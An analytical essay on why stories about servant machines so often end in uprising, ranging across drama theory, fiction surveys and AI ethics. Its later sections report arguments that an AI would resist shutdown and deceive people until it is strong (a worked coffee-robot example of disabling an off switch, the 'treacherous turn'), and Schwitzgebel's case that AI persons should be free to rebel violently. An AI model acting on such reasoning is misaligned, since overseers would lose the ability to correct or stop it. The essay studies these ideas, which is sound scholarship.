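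Isaac Asimov began reading science fiction in the 1930s and soon tired of one plot. "Robots were created and destroyed their creator," he wrote in the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, repeating the sentence twice more to convey the monotony. A University of Michigan page on his books reproduces the passage, in which he blames the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* for this "dull hundred-times-told tale". Asimov also resented its moral, that scientists who seek too much knowledge deserve the consequences. He called the cliché the Frankenstein complex, according to Gizmodo's *How Isaac Asimov's Non-Deadly Robots Got Lethal*. In his own fiction the phrase means the fear of robots, and in "Little Lost Robot" a colleague accuses Susan Calvin of having it.

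Asimov's complaint suggests that many writers had no deeper reason for an uprising than having read one. But the plot already bored him as a teenager before the Second World War, which makes its lasting popularity harder to explain. Hubbard (1972), in a commentary on the *Poetics*, stresses that Aristotle wanted surprise, and that a predictable plot cannot give the pleasure of sudden realization. Perhaps surprise matters less than Aristotle thought. Greek audiences already knew what Oedipus had done, and they could still enjoy watching him find out. Audiences of robot films, similarly, usually expect the uprising before the engineers on screen do.

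Selection could also keep the plot common. Suppose, as an illustration, that writers produce 100 stories about servant machines and 20 of them end in revolt. Suppose also that each revolt story has a 40 percent chance of being published and remembered, while each of the others has a 10 percent chance. Readers will then remember about 8 of the 20 revolt stories and 8 of the other 80. Half the stories they remember end in revolt, although only a fifth of those written did.

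The effect grows if the next generation of writers imitates the stories they remember. Of their 100 stories, 50 will end in revolt. With the same chances as before, readers will remember 20 of those and 5 of the rest, so revolts will make up four-fifths of the stories they remember. Two rounds of a mild preference would be enough to make uprising seem the natural ending for any story about robots.

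Nobody has measured how much a revolt helps a story to be remembered, but a factor of four is probably too high. The nearest evidence is in *Narrative reversals and story success* (Knight, Rocklage and Bart, 2024), which used software to score how positive or negative the words were in nearly 30,000 films, television episodes, novels and fundraising pitches, and counted the points where the mood changed direction. Stories with more and larger reversals tended to do better. Among 8,663 novels on Project Gutenberg, those with the most reversals had an estimated 110 percent more downloads, approximately, than those with the fewest. If a revolt gave a story that whole advantage in being remembered, the story would be 2.1 times as likely to be recalled, and stories with revolts would rise from a fifth of those written to about a third of those recalled.

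The films that Knight and colleagues studied averaged about fourteen reversals of fortune, and an uprising can supply only a few of them. The number and size of the reversals together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in films' ratings and in novels' downloads. Audiences seem to like reversals, but nothing in the study suggests that they prefer uprisings to other kinds.

Selection may have skewed Asimov's view too. Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), about a robot who marries her maker and stays devoted to him until he dies, appeared in the years Asimov was complaining about. So did Binder's first story about Adam Link, a robot who gives up revenge.

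### Fictional evidence

The stories people remember also affect what they expect of real machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "Good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly dies out without warning. That might be much more likely than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. Bostrom advised people to treat dull scenarios as more likely and exciting ones as less likely, and pointed out that this could leave them more worried about extinction overall.

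Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He found that when he brought up AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They reasoned as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, even though they did not believe the films. Yudkowsky once reasoned this way himself. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

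Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a story is poor evidence, even when its author has thought hard about the future. One is that a storyteller has to pick a single outcome, while an honest forecaster spreads probability over many. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an ordinary crowbar with 20 percent.

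His other argument is about how much evidence it takes to single out one future. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking one out of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures takes 100 bits. A scriptwriter chose the future in *The Matrix* for his own reasons, but anyone who begins by asking whether AI will do what it does in the film acts as if they already had 98 of those bits and only four futures were left.

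If Yudkowsky is right, the number of uprisings in fiction is not evidence of how real servants would behave. It is no reassurance either, because a clichéd plot can still come true. He worried that thinking about marching robots would distract people from dangers that are harder to film. His warning against treating fiction as evidence also applies to literary critics. Kinyon can fairly use Hegel to interpret Radius, but Radius cannot be evidence that Hegel was right about servants, because Čapek made him up.

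### Servants who outwit their masters

Figaro, Brunetière's favourite servant, shows that conflict does not have to end in revolt. In *The Marriage of Figaro*, first performed publicly in Paris in 1784, five years before the Revolution, he has excellent reasons to rebel. Count Almaviva hopes to sleep with Figaro's bride by reviving an old privilege of his rank. Figaro is cleverer than the Count, and in a long speech he observes that the Count did nothing to earn his position except be born. Yet Figaro wants a wedding, and he gets one, mainly because his fiancée and the Countess swap clothes and fool the Count more effectively than Figaro does. At the end, the Count begs his wife's pardon and Figaro remains a valet.

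Plautus, who wrote comedies in Rome around 200 BC, built many of his plots around clever slaves. In *Pseudolus*, the slave Pseudolus warns his master, Simo, that he is about to be cheated, and bets that the trick will work anyway. He intercepts a soldier's letter and uses an impostor to get the young woman Simo's son loves away from the pimp who owns her. At the end Pseudolus is rich, drunk and belching in Simo's face, but he is still Simo's slave. The play opened in 191 BC, five years after Roman troops had put down a slave revolt in Etruria. Slaveholders in the audience had recent reason to fear their slaves, yet they apparently enjoyed watching one outwit his master.

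P. G. Wodehouse wrote about the valet Jeeves and his employer, Bertie Wooster, for nearly sixty years without an uprising. Jeeves is far more capable than Bertie and regularly gets his way, usually over clothes. In their worst quarrel, in *Thank You, Jeeves* (1934), Bertie refuses to stop playing his banjolele, so Jeeves gives notice and goes to work for somebody else. He comes back after a fire destroys the instrument. Jeeves can leave because he is an employee, and robots in fiction seldom have that option.

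The simple view may explain why films prefer a massacre to a trick, since a massacre is a much larger reversal and large reversals sell. But theatregoers do not expect a valet to slaughter the household, which would be just as large a reversal. Even the murderous butler of detective fiction was more of a joke than a convention. S. S. Van Dine's 1928 rules for detective writers forbade making a servant the culprit because it was too easy.

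Brunetière's law suggests a better answer. Comedy needs opponents on fairly equal terms, and Pseudolus and Simo are well matched, because Pseudolus is cleverer but Simo can have him whipped. The robots of *R.U.R.* outnumber and outfight everyone else, so the managers face an obstacle they cannot overcome, which makes the play a tragedy. But the need for conflict does not explain why Čapek made his robots that powerful, because weak robots could also have provided conflict.

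Stories about loyal machines can have plenty of conflict too. Asimov wrote nearly forty stories about robots that were built not to rebel, and most of them rely on ambiguities in the Three Laws of Robotics that govern the robots. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), a killing machine protects a ten-year-old boy from a newer model and obeys his orders, including one to stop killing people. The film earned several times as much as its predecessor, in which the same kind of machine was the villain. Adam Link also faces outside enemies. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) compares one of his scenes to the film *John Wick*, in which a man goes to war with the gangsters who killed his dog.

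Writers who need conflict have many kinds to choose from. *Les trente-six situations dramatiques* (1895), by Georges Polti, takes its number from the playwright Carlo Gozzi, who maintained that there were only 36 tragic situations. Revolt is eighth on Polti's list, but a servant would fit just as well into several of the others, such as a rescue, a self-sacrifice or a rivalry between superior and inferior.

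### Plots said to do without conflict

Some writers deny that stories need conflict. Their usual example is *kishōtenketsu*, a form with an introduction, a development, a twist and a conclusion, which began in Chinese poetry and spread through East Asia. Japanese teachers often explain it with a short verse about the daughters of a thread merchant in Osaka. The first line introduces the daughters, and the second gives their ages, sixteen and fourteen. The third turns to feudal lords, who kill with bows and arrows. In the fourth, the daughters kill with their eyes. The verse has a twist and a point even though nobody in it wants anything or stands in anybody's way.

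*The significance of plot without conflict*, a 2012 essay by the group Still Eating Oranges, concludes from this form that the Western belief in conflict is "insular nonsense". Brunetière certainly earned the criticism. He wrote that "The Orientals have no drama" and attributed this to their fatalism, even though he had published an article on the Chinese theatre eight years earlier.

Other accounts make a smaller claim. Oh (2025), in *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing*, argues that kishōtenketsu stories may contain conflict but are not driven by it. *The Moon Is Beautiful Tonight*, in The Millions, says that East Asian writers tend to plot without conflict, but admits that this is a generalization.

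One of Oh's examples, Emi Yagi's novel *Diary of a Void*, is about a kind of servant. Ms Shibata works in an office full of men who leave her to clean up after their meetings. One day she has had enough and falsely says that she is pregnant. She keeps up the lie for forty weeks, leaves work early, takes maternity leave and returns to find that her colleagues treat her slightly better. She says that it "wasn't supposed to be an act of rebellion", and Oh points out that she has no antagonist. But the novel still contains conflict, because she has a grievance and deceives the people she works for, as Pseudolus would have done.

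The South Korean film *Parasite* (2019) is even less peaceful, though the reference article *Kishōtenketsu* gives it as an example of this form, which supposedly does without conflict. A poor family lies its way into service in a rich household, as tutors, driver and housekeeper. They are polite, obedient and good at their jobs, but at a garden party near the end, the driver stabs his employer to death.

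A determined reader can find conflict in almost any story, perhaps even in the verse about the thread merchant's daughters, but then "conflict" means little more than change. The examples count more against Brunetière than against Aristotle. Stories evidently don't need two opposed wills, but all of these have a turn, which can be in what the reader understands. Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is a story of this kind about a servant machine. Klara, a robot companion to a sick girl, learns halfway through the book that the girl's mother may want her to take the girl's place. Klara responds by trying harder to save the girl. She ends up in a yard for discarded machines, going over her memories without resentment.

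### What makes a revolt believable

A servant can stop obeying without rebelling, by breaking down, leaving like Jeeves or asking for wages. Dramatic theory does not favour a massacre over these endings, or any of them over a massacre. Aristotle's rule that a reversal must seem probable does narrow the choice, but what seems probable depends on what the audience already believes about servants. The Athenians who laughed at Crates's self-washing cup liked reversals as much as anyone, but in 1921, a few years after the Russian Revolution, Čapek could make a world revolt believable with some broken crockery and a newspaper report.

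The need for drama therefore explains why something goes wrong in these stories and why the servant so often seems content beforehand, but not why audiences so readily believe that a good servant will turn on its masters. Memories of slavery and strikes could have taught them to expect this, as could earlier films. They may also have noticed that anyone who can run a factory without supervision could keep it for themselves.

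## The view that capable servants really are hard to keep obedient

According to the last of the five explanations, writers return to the uprising because they have noticed that capable servants really are hard to keep obedient. People want a servant clever enough for the work and obedient enough to do it their way, but the more they get of one, the less they can count on the other. A servant who could run a factory alone, for example, might decide to keep it, which would be a problem outside fiction too. If Yudkowsky is right about fictional evidence, films about robot revolts do nothing to support this view, so the argument has to work without them.

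### The philosopher in the Roman household

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that slavery is cruel and added that it contradicts itself. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must have run their less intelligent masters' lives instead of obeying them.

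Wiener also had a real machine in mind, an IBM program that played checkers. It adjusted its strategy by studying past games, and after ten to twenty hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought the makers of such machines already no longer had complete control of them. The machines also worked so fast that people might not understand what one was doing until it had finished.

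Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he described a kind of boss who surrounds himself with meek subordinates who work hard but are generally ineffective when they have to act without him. This boss is delighted to discover machines that work efficiently and dependably, "never talking back". Wiener found the same kind of subordinate in *R.U.R.* That description fits the robots in Domin's sales talk, but it hardly fits Radius.

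In most of Wiener's other examples, the servant does harm because it takes no account of what its owner meant. A factory programmed for maximum output fills up with bottles that nobody will buy, much as the victorious robots of *R.U.R.* run out of room for their goods. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A more intelligent paw might have left the son alive. The Greek slave, by contrast, gets his way because he understands his master so well. Both kinds of example are good reasons to supervise a powerful servant, but only the slave suggests that intelligence leads to disobedience.

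### Does judgement bring a wish for freedom?

Wiener stated his case about the slave in a few lines. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Orders never cover everything, so a servant doing difficult work has to use its own judgement.
2. A servant with judgement will sometimes disagree with its master about what to do.
3. When it disagrees, it will want to follow its own judgement instead of the master's.
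4. A servant far more capable than its master can do what it wants.

It follows that a sufficiently capable servant will sooner or later act against its master's wishes.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and the fourth is reasonable if the servant also has the means to act. The third is the weakest, because a servant can disagree with an order and still have no wish to disobey it. A lawyer may think a client foolish, say so, and draft the contract anyway. Wiener's Greek philosopher presumably wanted a comfortable life, or his freedom, before any Roman bought him, and his intelligence only showed him how to get these things.

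A weaker version of the third premise is still defensible. A servant that never departs from its orders is no better than the meek subordinates, so anyone who wants good work has to accept some independence. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) shows how hard that independence is to avoid. It includes a constitution, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, for a subordinate AI agent that carries out goals but never chooses them. Yet one article requires the agent to obey "lawful and reasoned commands", so it still has to judge which commands are reasoned.

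The third premise may seem so natural because, as Beth Singler (2018) observes in *AI slaves*, people "understand servitude as antithetical to minds". Many assume that AI researchers are trying to build minds and that those minds will want to be free, yet they still hope for better servants. An American advertisement from the 1950s promised that slavery would return by 1965, without a civil war, because the slaves would be robots. Singler offers examples rather than a survey, but her observation would explain why audiences accept Radius's demand to have no master even though he names no injury. The belief is not universal, since Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature.

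The Alignment Forum post *why care about ai personhood* suggests a better defence of the premise. It predicts that future AI systems that are self-aware persons with free will would reflect on their goals, values and position in the world. A servant that reflects might well decide that it no longer wants to serve, though it might also find that it likes the work, as many human employees do.

### Resisting shutdown without resentment

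Another version of the argument doesn't assume that machines want freedom. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care. Its goal is to win at chess, and it can't win while it is off, so it has a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win more often, and to stop anyone from changing its goal.

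Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which contradicts the idea that a clever machine is bound to want its freedom. But he also held that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. In his most famous example, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips, including people.

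A robot's final goal hardly affects whether it has a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose its only goal is to fetch coffee. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owner will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it will succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. Disabling the switch rules out interference but takes a little time, which lowers its chance of success from 90 to 88 percent. Since 88 is more than 81, the robot disables the switch. Whether the goal is fetching coffee or curing cancer, disabling the switch is the better choice whenever it lowers the chance of success without interference by less than that chance multiplied by the chance of shutdown.

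The robot in this example is certain about what it wants. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a robot that wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of doing good, worth +1, and a 40 percent chance of doing harm, worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.2 on average, and giving up is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only when it is harmful, the average rises to 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, although that reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain or the owner makes more mistakes. So capable machines won't necessarily resist shutdown, but their designers have to do something to prevent it.

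This argument also explains why the machines in these stories obey at first and then suddenly revolt, even if they harbor no resentment. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, and strikes once they can no longer stop it. The argument also fits the leaflet in *R.U.R.* that tells the robots to kill everyone but spare the factories and railways.

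This argument does not explain the grievance. Radius announces that he wants to be master while people can still scrap him. A machine that was only protecting its plans would have apologized and returned to its work in the library. *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) quotes a similar point from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2001 that it was "outright silly" to expect "hidden, burning resentment" from an AI. He argued that people resent exploitation and low status because their ancestors competed for food and mates in tribes, and a machine has no such ancestors. He wrote this long before engineers trained AI systems on human writing, which contains plenty of resentment. HAL, which kills to prevent its disconnection and protect its mission, fits Omohundro and Bostrom's description much better than Radius does.

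### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a disaster caused by servants who never rebel. Underhill sells household robots in a small town. One day he finds a new shop run by humanoids, sleek black machines far better than anything he stocks. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for nothing, and within days they are running the police and the banks, and Underhill is out of business.

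They soon take over his house as well. The new doors open only for humanoids. They don't let his wife cook, because kitchen knives are dangerous, and nobody may drive a car. His daughter, who had dreamed of being a great violinist, gives up because she will never play as well as the machines. The humanoids are always polite, but if somebody remains unhappy, they operate on that person's brain.

Underhill's wife has taken in an elderly lodger named Sledge, who invented the humanoids on a distant planet. One of his earlier discoveries had led to weapons and a devastating war, so he built machines that would keep people from hurting each other. He also made them so that no human could tamper with them or turn them to another purpose. When he realized what he had done, he could not change them either. Underhill helps him build a device to destroy the central brain that controls every humanoid,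 but it fails. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, terrified of the same operation, assures them that he is perfectly happy. A humanoid drives him home, and he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

Williamson later connected the story with the atomic bomb and a feeling that well-meant inventions could turn out disastrously. The story owes nothing to slave revolts, since the humanoids have no grievance and want nothing for themselves. They become masters, in a way, by following their instructions, and people sink into the idle dependence that Hegel saw in the lord. The humanoids constantly disobey individual people, refusing someone a kitchen knife, for example, because it could cut him. A servant ordered both to obey people and to protect them has to choose when the two conflict,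 and the humanoids always choose protection.

The New Atlantis suggests that if a real AI made a speech while destroying humanity, it would probably say it was doing so for our own good. Williamson's humanoids talk much like this. They also fit what Omohundro's argument suggests about a well-meaning machine. Even if Sledge had not made them tamper-proof, they would have had good reason to protect the central brain from him, because they could not guard anybody without it.

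Obedience can go wrong through indifference as well as excessive care. In *ant aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines people who have somehow come to serve ants. They are much more capable than the ants and do their tasks well, without resentment. When the ants begin dying in large numbers, the people aren't sure this calls for a response, so they keep helping the survivors and are "not especially troubled".

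### Robots as tools

The simplest reply is to build servants that have nothing to resent. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that people design robots and choose their goals, so a robot can mind frustration only if somebody makes it mind. Bryson wants manufacturers to make sure that owners owe their robots nothing. Manufacturers should back up a robot's memory elsewhere and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire, and they should avoid giving it a human shape where possible. While working on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, Bryson was astonished that well-educated colleagues thought it would be wrong to unplug it, even though it didn't work.

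Bryson used "slaves" to mean "servants you own", but later said in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that the title was a mistake because people cannot hear the word without thinking of human beings. The philosopher David Gunkel objects to the idea as well as the word. The abstract of his 2023 chapter, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), says such proposals amount to "Slavery 2.0". He notes that the Romans treated slaves as something between a person and a thing.

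Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, says that *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* are about modified clones, not robots. This is accurate enough for *R.U.R.*, whose robots are made of flesh. Bryson's rule would also have forbidden Dr. Gall's work on pain, which gave the robots something to resent. The rule convincingly answers the fear of resentment, but it doesn't deal with Omohundro's chess player, which resents nothing and still disables its off switch. Bryson replies in effect that all of a robot's goals come from people, but so did the wish in "The Monkey's Paw", which was granted in a way that harmed the people who made it.

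### Servants who want to serve

*The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends a stranger possibility, in which the servants are persons who want to serve. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen finds guilt in robot stories, as many critics do. People enjoy the fantasy of a robot servant, feel that this would be slavery, and so imagine that the robot's misery will drive it to revolt. Petersen's solution is to remove the misery. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes a person to any specification at the push of a button. One button produces somebody who gets as much pleasure from clean, folded laundry as most people get from a good meal.

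Petersen asks what would be wrong with pushing the launderer button. He argues that everybody has desires they did not choose, and that Labradors enjoy fetching although people bred them to do it. The launderer can't complain that it would have been better off as a sculptor, because the sculptor button would have made somebody else. If the world ran out of laundry, the launderer's makers would even have a duty to dirty some clothes for it. Petersen admits that he can't always shake the feeling that something here is "ethically fishy". He also concedes that a real person must be able to reason its way out of its desires, and that if the launderer ever did so, forcing it to continue would be wrong. He thinks this might be about as rare as a human giving up food and sex, but his design still can't guarantee obedience.

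In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) argues that creating such servants would damage their autonomy, even if they are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. A servant that cooks only because somebody is hungry, and cleans only because somebody likes a clean room, has no desires that are really its own. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to her husband's preferences about what she wears, whom she hosts and what she does. Petersen's launderer partly escapes this objection, because it loves laundry for its own sake. But Bales also objects to giving anyone desires in order to make them useful to their maker.

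Petersen and Bales disagree most sharply about whether a mind's history matters. Petersen imagines that evolution might one day produce a person with the same desires as one from the Person-o-Matic, and finds it odd to call only one of them free. Bales answers with the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Ann, a hard-working student, and Beth, whom a dean hypnotizes until her mind matches Ann's. Most people would say Beth has lost some of her freedom, even though the two now think alike. The example is persuasive, but the dean overrode desires Beth already had, whereas a new machine has no earlier desires to override.

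Bales also rejects the view that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm, but he is still wrong to do it.

In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to servants like Klara, the devoted robot in Ishiguro's novel, because they lack self-respect. He compares her with the animal in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that recommends parts of its own body to the diners. He does not object to working for others, and describes a man at his university who has happily cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A self-respecting robot could live like that, but it would quit if conditions became bad enough, and it would not give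 up its motorcycle just because somebody wanted it.

Schwitzgebel concludes that any AI with the moral standing of a human being should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, violently if necessary. He calls an AI safe and aligned if it can be relied on never to act against human interests and shares human goals. Such an AI could not rebel, so he argues that nobody should build an AI person that way. He allows exceptions, such as when a safe AI person is the only way to save humanity.

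None of this supports the prediction that capable servants will revolt. Bales says that willing servants might well feel no resentment, and Schwitzgebel complains that Klara could not even want freedom. Both object to happy servants because they think somebody might succeed in making them. Their objections would have little point if minds and servitude were as incompatible as the public Singler describes believes.

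Schwitzgebel's advice could still make an uprising more likely. Helena followed something like it in *R.U.R.* when she persuaded Dr. Gall to make the robots more like people, and the robots he changed led the revolt. Schwitzgebel might reply that the firm should then have stopped selling them. He also recommends avoiding the problem by making safe AI only when people know it lacks human-like moral standing, for example because it isn't conscious.

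Two works raise problems for this solution. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without feelings could still be a person in John Rawls's political sense if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life, so leaving out consciousness would not be enough to avoid making a person. Alexander Pruss (2026) objects even to making an AI person so that it can live freely, because freedom would still be a purpose imposed by its makers. His objection rules out both Schwitzgebel's self-respecting robot and Petersen's launderer, and leads back to Bryson's advice to make only tools.

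The methods used to make such a servant safe may harm it more than its service does. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) tells the story of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers have to show that she is safe before anyone can put her to work, so they secretly place her in virtual situations to see how she behaves. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual safety methods, which include confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, could easily wrong a being with moral interests. They want developers to delay such systems until somebody has solved these problems. Their argument is about ethics and does not forecast a revolt, though Emma would have a better reason to turn on her makers than any Radius gives.

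## How common the plot is, and which explanation fits the cases

All five explanations assume that stories about servant machines tend to end in revolt, but nobody seems to have counted how often they do. Asimov was already tired of such endings in the 1930s, and anyone brought up on the *Terminator* films probably expects them. Surveys of artificial intelligence in fiction have measured its tone, friendliness, villainy and gender, but not how many machines made to serve people obey at first and later turn on their masters.

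### What the surveys counted

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted people's hopes and fears about AI into four pairs. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work and fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires and fear that people will then have no use for each other. They hope for power over others and fear an uprising.

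Cave and Dihal pair the uprising with the wish for dominance, whereas an explanation based on slavery would pair it with the hope of a life without work. *R.U.R.* partly supports their pairing, since its robots revolt only after governments have bought them as soldiers. But the pairs are categories and do not show how many stories contain a revolt.

The Royal Society's 2018 *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* gives no count either. It sums up four workshops with more than 150 experts and covers the English-speaking West, especially Britain. One speaker had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, kept coming up in films about AI. That fits the uprising plot, but it would also fit Goethe's story, in which the broom keeps obeying an order that the apprentice can't cancel.

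Bloggers have done more of the counting. For Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), the designer Christopher Noessel rated 120 films and television shows from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). The overall average was slightly below zero. Over time, ratings started very low with *Metropolis*, peaked in the 1960s after a run of friendly robots, and then settled near the middle. American companies helped make 103 of the 120. Noessel also suggests that films use robot villains because they can be purely evil without insulting any country or ideology, which is a more mundane reason than any of the five explanations.

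A year later, Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019) came closest to separating servants from other machines. Noessel labelled 327 AI characters as free-willed, servants who improvise, servants who do only what they are told, or reluctant servants. Most were free-willed and very few were reluctant. All but four of the reluctant ones came from a single episode of *Black Mirror*, in which a programmer torments digital copies of real people.

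This is weaker evidence that latent resentment is rare on screen than it looks, because Noessel was studying gender and the labels suit that purpose better. The labels generally describe characters at the end of their stories, so a servant who breaks free could count as free-willed, as the robots of *Westworld* do. Sci-fi Interfaces also found a roughly even split between good, neutral and evil characters. But under Noessel's rules, a character who has to obey somebody can be at most "somewhat evil", however many people it kills. Any link between freedom and evil in these data therefore comes partly from the labels.

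The largest count is Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, which used a trained model to sort more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI appears in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films this decade, and it has been the villain about half the time for seventy years. If that share is right, it has not followed the rise and fall of strikes and unions. But the article doesn't report how often the model's labels matched a human reader's, and a villainous machine may be following a human villain's orders rather than rebelling.

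Machines look friendlier in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 115 artificial beings, mostly from novels. The researchers collected them with six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers. Fifty-five came from works first published in Japan and 52 from American ones. The researchers scored each being on qualities such as friendliness and consciousness, then used a statistical method to sort them into four types. The largest type consisted of 46 human-like beings, whose most common job was housework. They averaged 0.84 for friendliness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for all 115 works out to about 0.73.

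The collection was meant to be varied, however. Where several machines were alike, the experts kept only the original. That is sensible for mapping ideas, but it means the collection can't show how often writers repeat one. Skynet, the computer that starts the war in *The Terminator*, counts once no matter how many imitators it has. Osawa and colleagues describe simple machines that do damage because they are inflexible, and helpers like HAL that may run out of control when their orders conflict, but they give no figures for either kind.

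The uprising plot is therefore less common than Asimov's complaint suggests. Perhaps half the AIs in films are hostile, an unknown share of those are rebellious servants, and friendly machines are common everywhere. An explanation has to account for why revolt is one of the standard endings and why so many people remember it as the only one.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to compare if each one is first turned into predictions about where revolts will appear, what will set them off and whose side the audience will take.

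| Explanation | Where and when | What sets off the revolt | Whose side the audience takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of slavery and forced labour | Societies with forced labour or strikes, especially after real revolts | Cruelty, if the story descends from slaves' memories; nothing the master can see, if it descends from slaveholders' fears | The servants' or the masters', depending on whose memory it is |
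| Hegel's master and slave | Anywhere a servant has a self | A master who won't recognize the servant as free | The servant's, until it becomes a master |
| Psychoanalysis | Wherever people deny something that the machine stands for | A reminder of what they deny | Both, since people fear the monster and enjoy the damage |
| Dramatic conflict | Any period, but mostly in plots full of action | Whatever produces the biggest turn | Either |
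| Capable servants are hard to control | Stories about powerful machines, with more of them as real machines improve | A clash of goals, or an attempt to switch the machine off | Usually the people's |

The explanations disagree most sharply about cruelty. If robots rebel for the reasons that slaves did, or because nobody recognizes them, then masters who treat them as equals should be fairly safe. If capable servants are hard to control, good treatment should make little difference, and a powerless servant should be harmless even if it is miserable. The historical explanation can also account for well-treated robots that rebel, because slaveholders feared even servants who had no complaint. It is therefore hard to refute unless its defenders specify whether the stories reflect the slaves' reasons for revolt or the slaveholders' fears.

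### Ten stories compared

These ten stories were made between 1921 and 2021. They include some of the best-known revolts and several stories that could have ended in revolt but didn't.

| Story | Servant's job | Mistreatment | Awakening | Motive for turning on people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1921) | Every kind of labour, later war | The firm scraps faulty robots | Yes, in the robots Gall alters | Radius wants to be master | Robots kill everyone except Alquist |
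| *Metropolis* (1927) | Impersonating Maria | None | None | None, since it follows its maker's plan | It incites a riot, and a crowd burns it |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Running a spaceship | None | Unclear | Conflicting orders, then the threat of disconnection | HAL kills most of the crew, and the survivor disconnects it |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Controlling America's nuclear weapons | None | It outgrows its makers' plans within days | Its task of preventing war | It takes over the world |
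| *Blade Runner* (1982) | Labour and combat in space colonies | Slavery and a four-year lifespan | Yes, as emotions develop | Wants to live longer | Roy kills his maker but saves the man hunting him |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Running America's defences | None | Yes | Sees all people as a threat | Nuclear war, then a human resistance |
| *Robot & Frank* (2012) | Looking after an old man | Some rudeness | None | None | It stays loyal |
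| *All Systems Red* (2017) | Guarding people for hire | A built-in device that can punish it | Yes, before the story starts | None, since it mainly wants to be left alone | It saves its clients and then leaves |
| *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) | Housework, care, police work | Beatings and worse | Yes, often after a shock | Wants freedom | Peaceful protest or war, depending on the player |
| *Klara and the Sun* (2021) | Companion to a sick girl | Her owners discard her | She has an inner life from the start | None | She stays loyal |

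Because the list is hand-picked, the share of revolts in it doesn't show how common the plot is, but the details show which conditions go together. In five of the stories a machine turns on people without being ordered to, and in *Detroit* it may. These revolts fall into two groups with little in common. The rebels of *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and *Detroit* look human, do the work of servants or slaves, and want something a slave might want. HAL, Colossus and Skynet have no human body and have suffered nothing, but they control a spaceship or a nuclear arsenal.

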